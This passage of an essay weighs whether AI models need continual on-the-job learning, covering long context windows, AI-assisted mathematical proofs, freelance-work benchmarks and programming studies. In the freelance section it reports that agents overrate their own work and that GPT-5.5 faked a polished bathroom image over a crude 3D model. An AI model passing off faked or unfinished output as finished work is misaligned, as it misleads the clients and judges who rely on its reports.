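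He also expects training runs to become more frequent. In a comment on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, he described developers adding a round of training every week and eventually every day, with more and more of the data coming from real work. Better methods would later replace the clumsy early ones. In June 2025 he put the chance that models would learn flexibly on the job by the end of 2028, four years before Patel's date, at 50%, mainly because he expected AI programmers to speed up the research. By December he thought it would take longer than his published scenario had allowed.

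Patel finds pooled experience at least as exciting. He describes the researcher Beren Millidge's idea of specialized agents that work and bring what they learn back to a shared model. But Patel expects diminishing returns. The first thousand AI consultants would learn a great deal, the next thousand less, and he doubts that the millionth would learn much that the others had missed.

This weakens his own case as well as Kokotajlo's. If what consultants need to know is mostly the same everywhere, a few thousand copies could learn it, and every later copy would start out trained. But ten thousand copies working for other people can't discover what is peculiar to one client. Daily retraining helps with such knowledge only if the developer keeps something separate for each client, which brings back the costs and privacy problems of private weights.

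### Broad training and a long context

Dario Amodei told Patel in a February 2026 interview that continual learning may be less difficult than it seems. He argued that broad training gives a model general abilities and that the context window lets it adapt to a particular case. A million tokens is already as much as a person would read in days or weeks. He thought that training and context together might be enough for most of what he expects from AI, and that lengthening the window was largely an engineering problem. He also thought developers would probably find a way to do continual learning.

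We can roughly estimate how much of an employee's experience on the job would fit in a model's context window. Six months of full-time work is about 1,000 hours. If she reads and hears 100 words a minute, that makes 6 million words, or about 8 million tokens, and a million-token window would hold an eighth of them. Much of what she hears is repetitive or unrelated to the work, so the useful part might well fit. The estimate leaves out what she sees, and what she tries and drops without telling anyone.

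Byrnes replies that Amodei confuses information with knowledge. A longer context window helps a model keep track of what is going on, he argues, but no window could turn GPT-2 into GPT-5. He imagines a data centre full of geniuses, sealed off from the world for a hundred years. If the geniuses were human, they would develop new sciences in that time. He doesn't believe that models could do this with their context windows alone, though he thinks they might reproduce what the people would do in the first minute.

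A century-long test demands more of a system than editing a podcast does. Amodei's view is much more plausible for a job that a trained person can master in six months than for founding a science. But it fails even for such a job if models continue to use a full context window less well than a nearly empty one. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI, quoted in Transformer, thinks that researchers pursue continual learning because it is such an attractive puzzle, and that larger systems will end up indistinguishable from human learners anyway. This autumn's gains at the board game Earthborne Rangers are consistent with his forecast but don't prove it. Sholto Douglas of Anthropic went further and predicted that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" during 2026. That has not yet happened with a few weeks of the year left, though a handful of models have learned to improve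 at a board game.

### Theorems

Mathematics gives the best evidence that models can do work of the highest quality without years of experience on the job. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to a conjecture Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs in a set of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Quanta Magazine (2026) called the result the first historically significant proof from an AI model. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* describes how a mathematician used Claude Fable 5 that July to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, a claim about when systems of polynomials can be reversed.

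Then in November Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician who had done this, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers, with Claude. He released the proof as 17 million lines in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The Lean community's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certifies that it is correct. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic has since used Claude to cut it to 76,000 lines (*AI #196*, 2026).

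A mathematical problem such as the Riemann hypothesis can be stated in full, so anyone who knows the definitions has all the information in it without spending months on the job. According to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), OpenAI published 377 results in October, most of which came from a single prompt. For this kind of work, what a model learned before release, plus a long stretch of thinking, evidently makes up for its lack of experience on the job.

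The larger proofs are a less clear case, because a great deal of learning may have happened during the work on them. Torres describes months of repeated work in which an expert, Alpöge, guided Claude towards the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge must have learned over those months which approaches were promising, so he may have accumulated some of the experience himself. In an earlier attempt at the same problem, Claude tried 650 ideas that failed and passed the checking to 60 copies of itself, according to Scientific American's *No, AI Didn't Just Solve the Thorniest Problem in Math*. That attempt produced a lesser theorem about the Riemann zeta function, and Anthropic calls the theorem an unintended by-product.

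A team of Claude agents translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean in a little under two weeks. They produced six billion tokens of output, enough to fill a million-token context window 6,000 times. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, the agents kept a plain-English description of every theorem statement so that they could search for earlier results and reuse them, which made the route to the final proof simpler. By the definition of learning used here, the system learned from experience, because its stored state grew and this improved its later work.

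So the mathematics shows that notes and a library can replace changes in the weights, at least over two weeks, but not that a system can do without learning. Lean also rejected every false proof before it could enter the library, which almost entirely removes the first of Greenblatt's two weaknesses. Office workers rarely have such a check, since no program can verify a note about what a client likes.

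The Riemann proof also bears on Byrnes's claim that models cannot build on ideas missing from their training. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio said the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years, which fits Byrnes's picture of a model recombining what it has read. But written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, and a proof of that length very likely had to define something new and then use it. Mathematicians will need to understand the proof before anyone can say how far it goes beyond existing concepts.

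### Freelance projects

Models do much worse at paid freelance work. The Remote Labor Index consists of 240 projects that professionals completed on the website Upwork, in fields including animation, architecture, data analysis and audio. The projects took a median of 11.5 hours and had a median price of $200, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. Each agent gets the client's brief and files. Three people then compare the agent's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it.

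| Best system at the time | Projects done to a professional standard |
|---|---|
| Manus, at launch | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, latest results | 21.25% |

The latest figure, from Scale Labs, is what 51 projects out of 240 would give. GPT-6 Astra is one project behind.

Failing at four projects in five is a large shortfall, but the test was not well suited to detecting a lack of learning on the job. It leaves out work that involves talking to the client and work whose results take months to judge. The freelancer usually started from much the same position as the model, with a brief and some files. When the researchers reviewed the failures of the first systems, they found that 45.6 per cent were of poor quality, 35.7 per cent were incomplete, 17.6 per cent had faulty files, and 14.8 per cent were inconsistent, such as a house that changed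 shape from one view to the next. Some had more than one fault. A person can notice a fault such as a video that stops halfway through by watching it, without months of experience in the job.

Carelessness of this kind suggests that agents check their own work poorly. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that agents tend to be too optimistic about their work. Results improved when a second agent opened the files, compared them with the brief and sent the work back for revision. But an AI judge could not replace human judges. One that the researchers had calibrated on older models passed 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's projects, while people passed 6.25 per cent. In one project, GPT-5.5 made a crude 3D model of a bathroom and used an image generator to fake a polished picture of it, which a judge could discover only by opening the model.

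An agent that mistakes bad work for good also has trouble learning, because it sees nothing to correct. If it recorded its failures as successes, it would learn the wrong lessons from them, and a better memory might make it perform worse.

A lack of practice does explain part of the shortfall in quality. When a client wanted a new stone in an engagement ring, Fable 5's design looked much better than earlier attempts, but the prongs that hold the stone were rounded in a way a professional would consider lazy. A jewellery designer has presumably learned about prongs from years of making rings. But she learned this before she met the client, and a model could learn it before release. The best score has risen more than eightfold from one release to the next, though some of the rise comes from better harnesses and a higher spending limit per project, which went from $30 to as much as $150.

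The Center for AI Safety also found that models did no worse on projects that had taken people longer. If the models' main problem were failing to learn as they worked, they would probably do worst on long projects. But a model could do badly at transcribing music, which takes a skilled person little time, and finish in minutes some digital art that would take a skilled person hours.

Other tests of office work give similar results. The best agent in Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, Gemini 4 Carbon, passes 45.9 per cent of 122 long professional tasks, though its average score is 77.4 per cent, so it apparently gets most of a typical task right but misses something that matters. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) examined the Remote Labor Index and two similar tests and concluded that their tasks are too self-contained for even high scores to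 show that AI could take over a whole profession. A model could therefore reach 100 per cent on the freelance projects and still disappoint an employer after six months. Patel's case would then be much stronger than it is now, while models still submit unfinished work such as half a video.

### Software

People are still heavily involved in programming, the work that models do most. This doesn't by itself show that the models have failed to learn.

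Some of the corrections people make to the models' writing may repeat ones from the week before, and only these repeats would show a failure to learn. Even an excellent programmer has to be told what to build, so a model's need for that kind of direction is not evidence of one. A company could count the repeated corrections by having its reviewers mark every comment they had made before.

More direct evidence suggests that experience of a particular project matters. In 2025 the evaluation group METR gave real problems from its own software to outside contractors, who were competent programmers but new to the code. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. The sample was small, and maintainers had sometimes written the faulty code themselves. Even so, the effect is far larger than most research on work experience would suggest, and it supports the first step of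 the argument for jobs like these.

METR also found that the contractors' times predicted the models' results better than the maintainers' times did, so the models of 2025 performed like able newcomers. An employer who replaced a maintainer with such a model would lose what the maintainer had learned. This loss is the best example so far of what Patel means.

But a contractor is slow partly because she needs time to read a project's code, its old discussions and ten years of corrections. A model can read much of this in minutes. Reading won't reveal what the maintainers never wrote down, though, such as why they abandoned an earlier design. Software teams write down more than most, which may be why models have got further in programming than in the jobs Patel was trying to fill.
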